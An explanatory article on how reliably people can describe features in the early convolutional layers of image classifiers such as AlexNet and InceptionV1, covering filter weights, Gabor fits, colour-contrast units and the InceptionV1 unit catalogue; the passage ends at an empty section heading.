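# Can people reliably describe the features in the early convolutional layers of image classifiers?

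## Early convolutional layers, and what it takes to describe a feature

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a category for it, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Through most of the 2010s, the leading classifiers were convolutional neural networks. These networks pass the picture through a stack of layers, each of which computes many small measurements from the output of the layer below. A training algorithm determines these measurements, rather than a person writing them by hand. It adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the last layer returns the right category often enough. The people who build a classifier therefore know how every measurement is calculated, but not in advance what any of them measures.

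Interpretability researchers try to supply the missing descriptions, and many start with the early layers, the first few convolutional ones. These layers are close to the input image and respond to small patterns such as edges, patches of contrasting colour and textures. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a blog post announcing a longer article of the same name, gives the usual account, in which a network first detects edges, then builds textures from edges, patterns from textures and parts of objects from patterns. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents, and a label is a word or short phrase that a person uses to describe it. Whether people can label early features reliably depends a good deal on what "reliably" means and on what exactly they are labelling.

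### One patch, one filter

A convolutional layer is built from filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The layer places a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant.

A 3 by 3 filter with weights −1, 0, +1 in every row can be applied to a greyscale image in which brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On a patch that brightens from left to right, with values 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 in every row, each row contributes −0.1 + 0 + 0.9 = 0.8, for a total of 2.4. A fainter edge, with 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 in every row, gives 0.6. A uniformly grey patch gives 0, however light or dark it is. Reversing the first patch, so that it darkens from left to right, gives −2.4.

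The layer then passes each sum through a rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: f(x) = max(0, x). The result is the activation at that position. The mirror-image edge therefore has the same activation as blank grey. "Vertical edge" would be a natural label for this filter, but about half of all vertical edges don't activate it.

The layer then slides the filter along and repeats the sum at each new position until it has covered the picture. The resulting grid of activations is an activation map, and the output channel that one filter produces is a unit. Many papers call a unit a "neuron". Others, including the longer article *Feature Visualization* (2017), use "neuron" for the activation at a single position and "channel" for the whole map, so counts of "neurons" can mean different things in different papers.

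### AlexNet and InceptionV1

Most of the evidence about early layers comes from two networks. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes one of them, now known as AlexNet. It was trained to sort images into 1,000 categories, using 1.3 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. The first of its five convolutional layers contains 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, where the 3 is for red, green and blue. Each filter moves across the image four pixels at a time, a stride of four. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech take the image as 227 pixels wide, which gives (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions along each side. Each first-layer filter therefore produces 55 × 55 = 3,025 activations per image.

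*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced GoogLeNet, a deeper network that interpretability researchers usually call InceptionV1. Its first five convolutional layers, conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, have 64, 64, 192, 256 and 480 units respectively, or 1,056 in all. The first-layer filters are 7 by 7 pixels and move two pixels at a time. The two "mixed" layers run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the resulting maps.

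Both networks are more than a decade old, and newer classifiers surpassed them long ago. Findings about "early layers" still very often come from one of these two, and they may not apply to other designs.

The first layer differs sharply from the other early layers. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) explains the difference in terms of template matching. The first layer's weights multiply pixels, so a filter of 11 by 11 by 3 weights has the same shape as a small colour picture and can be displayed as one. Among patches of equal overall strength, the patch that matches the filter yields the highest sum, so the picture of the weights also shows what the unit responds to most.

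From the second layer on, the weights multiply the activations of units in the previous layer. A second-layer filter in AlexNet has 5 by 5 by 48 weights. It takes input from only 48 of the 96 first-layer units because Krizhevsky and colleagues split the network across two graphics processors. One can still print these weights as 48 small grey squares, but a large weight means only that the filter responds more strongly when a particular first-layer unit is active at that position. A reader who cannot describe that unit learns very little from the weight. Shahroudnejad describes the difficulty as not knowing how the previous layer's outputs look in terms of pixels.

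A unit's receptive field, the part of the image that can affect its activation at one position, also grows quickly from layer to layer. For a first-layer AlexNet unit, it is the 11 by 11 patch under the filter. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a textbook chapter, lists a max-pooling step between this layer and the next, which keeps only the largest activation in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and moves two positions at a time. First-layer positions are 4 pixels apart, so each pooled value depends on 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels across, and neighbouring pooled values are 8 pixels apart. A second-layer filter five values wide therefore spans 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels. Its receptive field has more than twenty times the area of a first-layer unit's and can contain much more than an edge.

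### What annotators look at

Most units have no readable picture of their weights, so people usually label them from images, which are of two kinds.

Dataset examples are real images or patches chosen because they activate the unit strongly. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) gave crowd workers fifteen images with the relevant patches highlighted. Such examples show things the unit does respond to, but only things that happen to be in the dataset. If every strongly activating patch shows grass, the unit may respond to green, to fine vertical texture, or to both together, and the patches alone are not enough to tell which. The sample is also tiny. A single first-layer AlexNet unit produces nearly four billion activations over 1.3 million training images, and fifteen patches from the top of that range don't show what produces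 activations in the middle. An investigator can also draw examples from the whole range, which *Feature Visualization* lists as one advantage of using real images.

Feature visualisation synthesises an image to order. The procedure begins with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Shahroudnejad writes the goal as

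x* = argmax over x of ( fᵢ(x) − R(x) ),

where fᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i for image x, and R(x) is a penalty on images that do not resemble natural ones. The point of the exercise is to separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it in photographs. The penalty is there because without it the procedure tends to end in high-frequency noise that activates the unit strongly and means nothing to a human viewer. Unfortunately a penalty on high frequencies also suppresses sharp edges, as *Feature Visualization* concedes, and for early layers sharp edges are a large part of the subject.

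A synthesised image can also mislead, because by default it shows one extreme case. *Feature Visualization* gives an example from mixed4a, the layer just above the early ones. The optimised image for one unit had eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might reasonably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure had to produce several dissimilar images, some had no eyes and one curved upward, which made fur texture the better guess. Dataset examples broadly supported that guess, and they included a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

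### When one unit is not one feature

The units described so far each respond to one feature, but some units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Feature Visualization* shows one in a later layer of InceptionV1 that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. A short label for such a unit will be either incomplete or a list.

Conversely, some features are distributed, meaning that a combination of units carries them and no single unit does. *Zoom In*, an essay on the internal structure of neural networks, therefore defines features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A person who inspects units one at a time could describe every one of them and still miss a distributed feature.

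The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation of why polysemantic units and distributed features might occur together. It holds that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring superposition from observed polysemanticity, citing work in which polysemantic units arose even though there were enough units for every feature to have its own.

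### Three meanings of "reliably described"

If someone looks at a unit's images and proposes a label, calling that label reliable could mean at least three things.

One test is whether several annotators, working separately, give the same label. This is demanding in a slightly arbitrary way, because agreement depends on vocabulary as well as perception. For one AlexNet unit, Zhou and colleagues report the label "horizontal lines" from a human annotator and "crosswalk" from their automatic method. Both labels fit the images, and whether they count as the same answer depends on how strictly someone scores them.

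Another test is acceptance, in which other people read the finished label alongside the images and vote on whether it fits. This test is much easier to pass, because readers may accept a phrase they would never have written.

The last is prediction, which means that a person or a program can use the label to work out how the unit will respond to images that weren't used to choose the label. The unit should respond where the label applies and nowhere else.

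People can agree on a label for a unit even when it predicts the unit's responses poorly. For example, a hypothetical unit in the second or third layer might respond whenever orange lies directly above blue across a roughly level boundary. Its fifteen strongest patches in a collection of photographs happen to come from sunsets over water. Three annotators working independently all write "sunset at sea", and ten other people who see the label and the patches all accept it. When tested on new images, the unit does not respond to a red sky over grey water, but it responds strongly to an orange towel hanging over blue tiles and to the hem of an orange jacket above a pair of jeans.

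A specialist might, after some experimenting, propose "orange above blue, boundary within 20 degrees of level", which predicts the new images almost perfectly. But annotators who see only the original fifteen patches will still write "sunset", "horizon", "sea" and "orange sky", and hardly any will arrive at the specialist's phrase unprompted. If somebody had suggested "colours", most voters would probably have accepted it, though it rules out almost nothing.

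Real units also behave like the invented case. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines a family of units in InceptionV1 that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other. They often respond at the edge of an object, so "object boundary" would fit many of their dataset examples, but they also respond where the level of detail changes without an object boundary.

Prediction comes closest to what most people would mean by knowing what a unit does, and it is the test that annotators find hardest to pass by luck or by being vague. Its weakness is that the result depends on which new images are chosen. Zhou and colleagues treat a unit as active only where its activation is in the top 0.5% of its values across their dataset, so the rule "this unit is never active" is right at 99.5% of positions. A prediction test is only informative if it includes plenty of cases in which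 the unit responds and plenty of near misses in which it does not.

### Simple features that are hard to name

Early features have a reputation for being simple, but one study found them harder to label than deeper ones. In their history of the field, Barez and colleagues credit a 2014 study of AlexNet by Zeiler and Fergus with showing that early layers detect edges while deeper layers respond to increasingly complex patterns. Shahroudnejad treats the first layer as the only one that can be understood just by looking at its weights. But when Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to vote on labels, human-written labels won an average of 82% of votes in AlexNet's first layer and 91% in its fifth. They concluded that lower-level detectors, especially those for textures, are "more difficult to label".

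That result measures whether people accept a label they are given, and only for units whose labels other raters had already judged valid, so it doesn't show how often people would agree unprompted. Still, it counts against the assumption that simple features must be easy to describe.

The two claims may be about different things. A first-layer filter is simple in the sense that 363 numbers define it completely, but ordinary English, which has a word for a spoon, has none for a dark-to-light edge six pixels wide and tilted thirty degrees from the vertical. In that case, the features would be simple but hard to describe because English lacks the words. Alternatively, the reputation for simplicity may rest on the first layer alone, and units two or three layers further up, with their larger receptive fields and their weights on other units, may not be simple in any sense. A better vocabulary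 would help people describe the tilted edge, but it would do little for a unit that responds to several unrelated things.

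## Reading the weights of the first layer

An investigator who lacks a word for a first-layer feature can at least look at its weights, as numbers or as a small picture. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe in *Visualizing Weights* that researchers quite often publish pictures of first-layer weights but hardly ever look at the weights of any other layer.

*Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), a book on game-playing programs, gives the few lines of code needed to load VGG16, a classifier from 2014, and print its first-layer weights. The layer has 64 filters, each with one 3 by 3 grid of weights for every colour channel. For the first filter and the first channel, the rows of the grid are (0.42, 0.37, −0.06), (0.27, 0.03, −0.36) and (−0.05, −0.26, −0.35).

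The weights in the upper left are positive, those in the lower right are negative, and those on the diagonal between them are close to zero. All nine add up to 0.01, so a patch with an even amount of this colour contributes almost nothing. "Diagonal edge" is a reasonable first guess, but the filter's other eighteen weights could change it completely. The filter responds where light meets dark if the grids for the other two channels look much the same, and where one colour meets another if their signs are reversed.

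### What a weighted sum leaves open

Even the full set of weights doesn't determine which phrase to use. The last section's greyscale filter, with columns −1, 0, 1, has a response of 3 to patches with columns (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0.5, 1). The first two patches contain sharp edges in different places and the third is a smooth gradient, so "edge" and "gradient" fit this filter equally well. The patch's middle column can contain anything, even random speckle, without changing the response, because the filter multiplies it by zero.

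Looking at the strongest examples would not help, because all of these patches produce a response of 3, the largest this filter can give to pixels between 0 and 1.

Even more kinds of patch can produce a weaker response. A response of 1 can come from a single white pixel in the right-hand column of a black patch, or from a faint edge that runs the full height of the patch and brightens from 0 to one third. A diagonal edge, with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), gives 2.

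The general point is a small piece of algebra. If w is the list of weights and x is the list of pixel values, then before the layer adds its constant and applies the rectifier, the response is

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Any change d to the patch for which w · d = 0 leaves the response the same. A filter with nine weights has eight independent changes of this kind, and an AlexNet filter with 363 weights has 362. All patches with the same weighted sum produce the same response, because the constant and the rectifier act only on that sum. The rectifier also sets every negative sum to zero, so patches with different negative sums produce the same response too. The complete description of a first-layer unit is therefore its list of weights and its constant, and any phrase is a summary of these numbers.

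A summary of a filter can still predict its response well, because photographs contain only a small fraction of the possible pixel patterns. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found that the colour values of two pixels had a correlation above 0.5 even when the pixels were ten apart. Isolated white pixels on black are rare in photographs. The summary "vertical edge, dark on the left" might therefore predict the filter's response to nearly every photograph but fail on many artificial patches.

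### The Gabor function

For striped filters, there is a more exact summary than an English phrase. The Gabor function came into the study of classifiers from neuroscience, where it describes simple cells, the cells in the brain's primary visual cortex that respond to bars and edges at one orientation. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give the weight at pixel (i, j), counted from the centre of the filter, as

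w(i, j) = exp( −(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ² ) × cos( 2πu/λ + φ ),

where u = i cos θ + j sin θ and v = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

Here u is the distance from the centre measured across the stripes, and v is the distance measured along them. The cosine produces alternating positive and negative stripes, and the exponential makes them fade towards the edge of the filter. Five numbers fix the pattern:

- θ, the orientation, is the direction in which the weights alternate. The stripes themselves run at right angles to it.
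- λ, the wavelength, is the distance in pixels from the middle of one positive stripe to the middle of the next.
- φ, the phase, sets where the stripes fall relative to the centre. At φ = 0, a positive stripe runs through the middle with a negative one on either side, and the filter responds to a light bar. A quarter of a cycle later, the boundary between a positive and a negative stripe runs through the middle, and the filter responds to an edge.
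- σ, the width, sets how far from the centre the pattern extends before it fades.
- γ, the aspect ratio, sets the shape of the region that the pattern covers. At γ = 0.5 this region is twice as long along the stripes as across them.

Imamura and Arizumi (2021), in *Gabor Filter Incorporated CNN for Compression*, add three parameters to the Gabor function: an amplitude, which scales the whole pattern, and two coordinates for its centre, because a learned pattern may be off-centre in its grid. They fit each filter by trying every combination of a few set values for each parameter, 490,000 in all for a 7 by 7 grid, and keeping the closest match.

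The eight parameters of a Gabor function can replace the 121 weights in one colour channel of an AlexNet filter. Three of them, orientation, wavelength and phase, also help describe features that have no everyday name, such as a dark-to-light edge six pixels wide and tilted thirty degrees. In one channel of a 3 by 3 filter, however, the eight parameters replace only nine weights, so even an excellent fit would show very little. Three pixels are also too few to tell whether stripes fade or stop abruptly. Many newer networks have first-layer filters of this size, and for them "Gabor filter" and "difference between two sides of a patch" are practically the same description.

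### Colour contrast

The formula describes a single grid, but a filter that takes colour images has three. When all three contain roughly the same Gabor pattern, the filter responds to edges in brightness. When the grids have opposite signs, it responds to differences in colour.

Suppose a filter two pixels wide has weights of +1 on the left and −1 on the right in the red channel, −1 and +1 in the green channel, and zero in the blue. A pure red pixel to the left of a pure green one gives 1 + 1 = 2. A white pixel to the left of a black one gives 1 − 1 = 0, because the red and green weights cancel, and two red pixels also give 0. This is a colour-contrast filter, and the obvious label for it is "red to the left of green". But red to the left of black or blue gives 1, so the label leaves out some weaker responses.

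Mély and Serre distinguish two kinds of colour-sensitive cell in the visual cortex. In a single-opponent cell, one colour in the centre raises the response and the opposite colour in the surrounding ring lowers it. These cells are only weakly selective for orientation. A double-opponent cell combines opposite colours with opposite positions, as the two-pixel filter does, and can respond to a boundary between colours at a particular angle. The two patterns need different labels, but a viewer who sees only a small two-coloured blob may have trouble telling them apart.

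### How many filters fit

The observation that first layers contain these patterns dates back to 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues published pictures of AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes the same filters as blobs and as oriented edges and bars of various sizes. *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (2024) states that first layers are known to learn Gabor-like filters "in a wide range of settings". Shahroudnejad makes the stronger claim that first-layer filters always contain oriented edges and, if the images are in colour, opposing colours, whatever the architecture or the training data.

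Even if it is true that first layers contain Gabor filters, a layer with two clean ones and sixty-two scrambled filters would fit that claim. How much of a layer people can describe depends on the share of its filters that are clean. The available figures for that share come from quite different measures, so averaging them would be misleading.

According to Dynamically Typed, a newsletter on machine learning, 85% of the filters in InceptionV1's first layer (about 54 of 64) fall into two families, one for lines and one for contrasting colours. This is a count by eye, and it includes filters that fit their family only loosely. The researchers who sorted the filters by hand call them "messy" and say that in other networks the two types are much closer to the ideal forms. They think this is probably because the training signal, which starts at the output and passes back through every layer, reached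 the early layers only weakly, but they say they have no way of knowing. InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Both make deep networks much easier to train.

*Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports a mean correlation of 92.61% between selected first-layer filters and their Gabor approximations. At that correlation, the approximation leaves about 14% of the variation in a filter's weights unexplained (1 − 0.926² ≈ 0.14). The fit is close, but the filters were a selection, and the network had an additional filtering stage before the first layer. With that stage, the layer contained only filters sharply tuned to orientation, but without it the layer also contained smooth round blobs, which have no orientation to fit.

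The least favourable figures come from *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), which compares an untrained network with random weights to networks trained under four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. The score for Gabor-like structure is the strength of a filter's strongest frequency divided by the average over all frequencies, so a filter with clean stripes scores high. Filters trained with backpropagation, the standard method, scored 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.52 across filters, and the random filters scored 1.73. In all five networks, the filters looked like patches of opposing colours rather than oriented stripes.

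A small grid of random numbers in three colour channels will usually have one tint on one side and a different tint on the other, so the filters of an untrained network may also look like patches of opposing colours. A viewer who gives a trained filter that label may therefore be describing something that training did not produce. The label might still predict the unit's response well, since the response depends on the weights and not on where they came from, but it would be poor evidence that the network had learned to detect colour contrast.

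Chowers and Weiss tried a measure that doesn't require any single filter to have a recognisable form, and that works for 3 by 3 filters. They first find the principal components of the training patches, a set of patterns u₁, u₂, … ordered by how much of the variation among patches each accounts for. In photographs each component is roughly a wave of one frequency. They then compute how sensitive the whole layer of K filters is to each:

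eᵢ² = (1/K) × Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)².

The resulting energy profiles were nearly identical across random initializations, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Correlations between two different architectures, VGG11 and ResNet18, were 0.80 to 0.92. A trained layer's profile had close to zero correlation with its profile before training. Training therefore changes the first layer a great deal and consistently shifts its energy towards middle frequencies.

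This consistency doesn't contradict the low Gabor scores from CIFAR-10. The energy profile describes the filters jointly, and it stays the same when the filters are replaced with certain mixtures of one another (any orthogonal transformation). Two networks could therefore have the same profile even if one had a clean stripe in every filter and the other had the same stripes blended in this way, so that no filter had an obvious name. The consistency shows that first layers do similar work in different networks, but it is much weaker evidence that people could label the individual units.

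Some newer designs, including ConvNeXt and most vision transformers, first cut the image into separate patches and multiply each patch by a set of weights. Those weights also multiply pixels, so one can display them in the same way, and the algebra above still applies. Stripes and colour contrasts may or may not be as common among them, since the counts and fits above all come from overlapping filters. An overlapping filter is applied to a given edge at several offsets, while a filter that moves a whole patch at a time is applied to it at only one.

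### Untidy filters in well-trained networks

Poor training is probably not the whole reason for InceptionV1's messy filters, because a later network has them too. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) show excerpts from the first layer of a ResNet-34 that they trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, and describe its filters as noisy, high-frequency patterns. ResNet-34 uses batch normalisation, so the lack of it cannot be the only cause of messy filters.

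In their main experiment, Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on ordinary photographs to reproduce the predictions of a network that had learned from event-camera recordings. An event camera records only changes in brightness. The new network's first layer had smooth filters of the familiar kinds: single colours, opposing colours and Gabor-like stripes. These filters are easier to describe than those of a ResNet-34 trained in the usual way, but the new network was much less accurate, scoring 53.5% on ImageNet against 73.9%.

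Pictures of selected filters can be misleading, however. Kihara and colleagues rescaled each filter's weights to fill the range from 0 to 1 for display, so a filter with tiny weights looks as strongly patterned as one with large weights. They also trained an intermediate network that learned partly from the event-camera network and partly from the correct categories. Across its entire first layer, neighbouring weights correlated about as strongly as in the ordinary network. They note that individual filters can differ from the average over all of them.

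Classification doesn't depend much on whether people can describe the first-layer filters. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer of several VGG networks at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above. On CIFAR-10, the deeper networks performed about as well as they did with a trained first layer. Most filters in a random first layer have no apt name, but the later layers compensate.

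At least for small images, engineers can build a first layer in which every unit has an exact short description, with little loss of accuracy. Imamura and Arizumi widened the first-layer filters of two networks from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7, replaced them with their closest Gabor functions, and continued training with only the Gabor parameters adjustable. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 reached 93.11%, against 93.30% with unrestricted filters of the same size, and ResNet-20 reached 91.42%, against 91.48%. VGG-16 needed only about 13 of its 64 filters to stay at that level. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* also reports accuracy close to that of standard networks on several datasets, and sometimes better.

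"Responds to edges" is a safer description of a filter than "edge detector", because two proposed explanations of edge filters don't require edges to be useful for recognising objects. Chowers and Weiss found nearly the same energy profile, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, when they trained networks on randomly assigned categories, for which no feature of the image is useful. They attribute the profile to the way gradient descent, the usual training procedure, interacts with the correlations between neighbouring pixels. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on the images at all. A wave that passes through any convolution comes out as the same wave with a different strength and offset, so waves are the natural components for a convolutional layer to use, and a wave confined to a small window is a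 Gabor filter. This explanation fits a 1986 experiment in which striped filters developed from random noise, but it fits less well with the CIFAR-10 networks whose filters scored hardly higher than random ones.

### Pairs of opposite sign

Many first-layer filters have a near-exact negative elsewhere in the layer. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) scaled each AlexNet filter to length 1 and found the filter in the same layer that had the lowest dot product with it. A dot product of −1 would mean an exact opposite. The lowest dot products were clearly negative in AlexNet's first layer, while those for random filters are only slightly below zero. Side by side, the paired filters look like photographic negatives of each other. The effect faded gradually in deeper layers.

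The likely reason is the rectifier, which sets a filter's negative response to a mirror-image edge to zero. Later layers can then get information about that edge only from another unit, such as a filter with every sign reversed. The reversed filter has the same Gabor parameters, except that φ is shifted by half a cycle.

Shang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the rectifier with a version that outputs two numbers for each filter, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so that one filter covers both directions and no pair is needed. The pairs then disappeared. On CIFAR-10, a network with this change and half as many weights had an average error of 9.44%, compared with 10.20% for the original, which suggests that the second member of each pair had been largely redundant.

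The label "vertical edge" will therefore often apply to two units that are never active at the same position. To distinguish them, a label has to include which side is dark. People looking at a collection of patches could easily leave that out, because they rarely mention it when describing edges in everyday language.

### Why the method stops at the second layer

Second-layer weights apply to first-layer units instead of pixels. In InceptionV1, each second-layer filter is one position wide, so it is a list of 64 numbers, one for each first-layer unit, with no spatial arrangement to display.

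One way around this is to multiply each of those 64 numbers by the known weights of the unit it applies to, then add up the results to get a picture in terms of pixels. Voss and colleagues call the products "expanded weights". This would work perfectly if the network had no rectifier, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so two layers would amount to one layer with larger filters.

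Multiplying out the weights gives an unreliable picture of a second-layer unit because it ignores the rectifier, which sets negative activations to zero. Suppose that a unit adds the rectified activations of a 3 by 3 filter with columns −1, 0, 1 and its negative, with columns 1, 0, −1. A patch with columns 0, 0, 1 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and its mirror image, with columns 1, 0, 0, gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the unit responds equally to a vertical edge in either direction. But multiplying out the weights gives −1 + 1, 0 + 0 and 1 − 1, which are all zero, so the picture is blank, as if the unit never responded to anything.

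A better way of drawing the picture would not solve this, because the unit responds most strongly to two opposite patches and a single set of pixel weights can match only one of them. InceptionV1's second layer contains such units, known as complex Gabor units. Voss and colleagues give another example from a later layer, mixed3b, where a unit responds to object boundaries. It receives input both from units that respond where fine detail gives way to a smooth area and from units that respond to the reverse, and the two contributions cancel out in the expanded weights.

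Weights in later layers can still look orderly. Hadji and Wildes fitted Gabor-like functions to the filters in every convolutional layer of AlexNet, ResNet50 and VGG16, and concluded that this form predominates throughout. But in a later layer, a striped grid of weights only shows where in the filter's receptive field another unit should be active or inactive for the filter to respond.

Voss and colleagues therefore label each grid of weights with a feature visualisation of the unit that supplies the input, in place of a name. This makes the weights readable again, but each description then depends on the descriptions in the layer below. If the visualisation of a first-layer unit doesn't show which side of the edge is dark, any description built on it will omit that too. There are also too many connections to read them all, so Voss and colleagues usually look at the largest weights. They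 say they don't know how much of a unit's behaviour comes from the many small ones.

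## Sorting early units by hand: the InceptionV1 catalogue

People can interpret weights beyond the first layer only after someone has described the units they connect. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI published a catalogue in which they tried to describe the units in the first five layers of InceptionV1. They sorted the 1,056 units into families, except for some that didn't fit any.

The project grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time thinking about every unit in the network. For each unit, the team looked at feature visualisations, dataset examples, the weights from the previous layer and how the next layer uses it. In the published version, readers can click on a unit to see its weights to the 50 units it is most connected to in each neighbouring layer, which gives some protection against cherry-picked examples. They can also download the full list of families.

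A few units became the subject of whole articles, while many got only a few minutes of attention. This is understandable, since even five minutes per unit adds up to 88 hours, but it means the catalogue mixes careful findings with first impressions.

A family is a group of units with similar features, often a dozen or so that respond to one pattern at different angles or in different colours. Families partly solve the problem of missing words, because once the team has coined a name for a pattern, it can describe each member by that name plus an angle or colour. The family name alone is much less specific. Two curve units that face opposite ways belong to the same family but respond to different images, so it is easier to sort a unit correctly than to label it correctly.

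### The first three layers

*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the catalogue classes 28 of the 64 units (44%) in the first layer, conv2d0, as Gabor filters. Dynamically Typed reports that Gabor filters and colour-contrast units together make up 85% of the layer, so about 41% are colour-contrast units and about ten units, or 15%, belong to neither family.

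For the second layer, conv2d1, Dey and colleagues list seven families: low-frequency, Gabor, colour-contrast, complex Gabor, multicolour, colour and hatch. They again leave some units uncategorised. The complex Gabor units are the clearest example of a family that the weights help identify.

An ordinary Gabor unit responds to stripes only when they fall in the right place. Suppose that stripes of the right width and angle slide sideways across its filter. In an idealised case, its activation is

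max(0, cos(ψ − φ)),

where ψ is the position of the stripes and φ is the unit's phase, both measured so that 360° is one full cycle. Second-layer filters are only one position wide, so a unit there works by combining different first-layer units at the same point of the map. The table shows what happens when it simply adds up first-layer units with different phases.

| Position of the stripes | One unit (0°) | Opposite pair (0°, 180°) | Two opposite pairs (0°, 90°, 180°, 270°) |
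|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the unit of opposite sign keeps the sum the same when the dark and light stripes swap. The sum still drops to zero when the stripes sit halfway between the two preferred positions. A second pair, shifted by a quarter of a cycle, responds most strongly at those positions, so the total of both pairs stays between 1 and 1.41 wherever the stripes are.

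Real units are less tidy than this. Olah's team found that complex Gabor units take input from several Gabor units at similar angles, and considered those of opposite sign the most important. The team claims only that complex Gabor units are relatively insensitive to an edge's exact position.

The name comes from neuroscience. Like a simple cell, a complex cell is selective for orientation and stripe width, but its response depends much less on where the stripes fall (Cadena, 2018, *Diverse feature visualizations*).

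A complex Gabor unit and an ordinary one can produce nearly the same synthesised image, because any single image must show the stripes in one particular position. A viewer who saw only one such image for each unit would give them the same label. Researchers can tell the units apart by checking the weights, which show that the complex unit combines opposite filters, or by synthesising several dissimilar images for the same unit, as Cadena does.

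In the third layer, conv2d2, filters are three positions wide, so they can combine neighbouring patterns from earlier layers. About a quarter of the layer's 192 units are line units, which respond more strongly to one longer line than to a set of parallel stripes. The team also found units for tiny curves, corners and diverging lines, and a single unit for a very small circle. Feature visualisations show these shapes assembled from short Gabor segments. Other units respond to textures or to one colour surrounded by another, and a handful respond to different textures on the two sides of the receptive field.

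The shape names are a little too definite, because all of these units also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shape. A line unit, for example, will also respond to a small curve that touches the line's position. "Line" therefore describes the unit's strongest responses better than its moderate ones. Cammarata's detailed investigation of the line families also turned up a new type, which the team calls "cliff line" neurons (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021, *Curve Circuits*).

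### Colour, detail and triangles in mixed3a

The colour-contrast units of the first three layers compare one colour with another, but some units in mixed3a, the fourth layer, compare colour with the absence of colour. These include black-and-white units, whose large weights are almost all negative and come from colour units in the layer below.

Their activation is roughly

max(0, b − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂ − …),

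where c₁, c₂ and so on are the activations of the colour units, w₁, w₂ and so on are the sizes of the negative weights, and b stands for everything else, including the unit's constant. The rectifier in the layer below has removed any negative values of c, so colour can only reduce the total. The remaining part, b, must therefore be positive for the unit to respond at all.

If b = 1 and each w is 0.8, a grey patch, which activates no colour units, gives 1. A strongly red patch that activates one colour unit at 1.5 gives 1 − 1.2, which the rectifier turns into 0. Olah's team summarises the circuit as "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or …)", but calls this rough. It is rough because the response to a faint tint depends on how many colour units the tint activates. One at 0.5 leaves an activation of 0.6, whereas three at 0.5 reduce it to 0. In this example, a reader could use the label "black and white"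 to predict the unit's response to grey and vivid patches, but not to a sepia photograph.

Dataset examples show this feature poorly. A viewer has to notice that the patches all lack colour, but the patches may share many other things, such as faces or old-fashioned clothes. The negative connections from colour units are easy to see in the weights.

Another mixed3a family, the high-low frequency units, responds where fine detail meets a smooth area. It has fifteen units, about 6% of the layer. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* traces their strongest weights to the same two groups of conv2d2 units, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse textures. On one side of the receptive field, the fine group raises the activation and the coarse group lowers it, and on the other side the signs are reversed. These weights match what one would expect from the label, which was chosen earlier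 by looking at images.

The method produced at least one surprise, involving unit 181 in conv2d2, which the team had described as responding to a contrast between textures. If that contrast were what mattered to unit 70 in mixed3a, a high-low frequency unit, the weights between the two should form a positive stripe down the middle, where the textures meet, but they did not. Unit 181 contributed much as an ordinary fine-texture unit would, and the team suggested that it may respond more strongly to fine patterns in general. Its label was probably not wrong, but it left out what the next layer mainly used.

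Triangle units raise a similar difficulty. Olah's team found units in mixed3a that combine lines into triangles, but later layers often seem to use them just as evidence of several edges, or together with many other units as evidence of an outward-curving boundary. "Triangle" describes the pattern that activates the unit most strongly, but not what the unit contributes to classification. People who label the unit from images alone have no reason to consider how later layers use it.

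### Where sorting broke down

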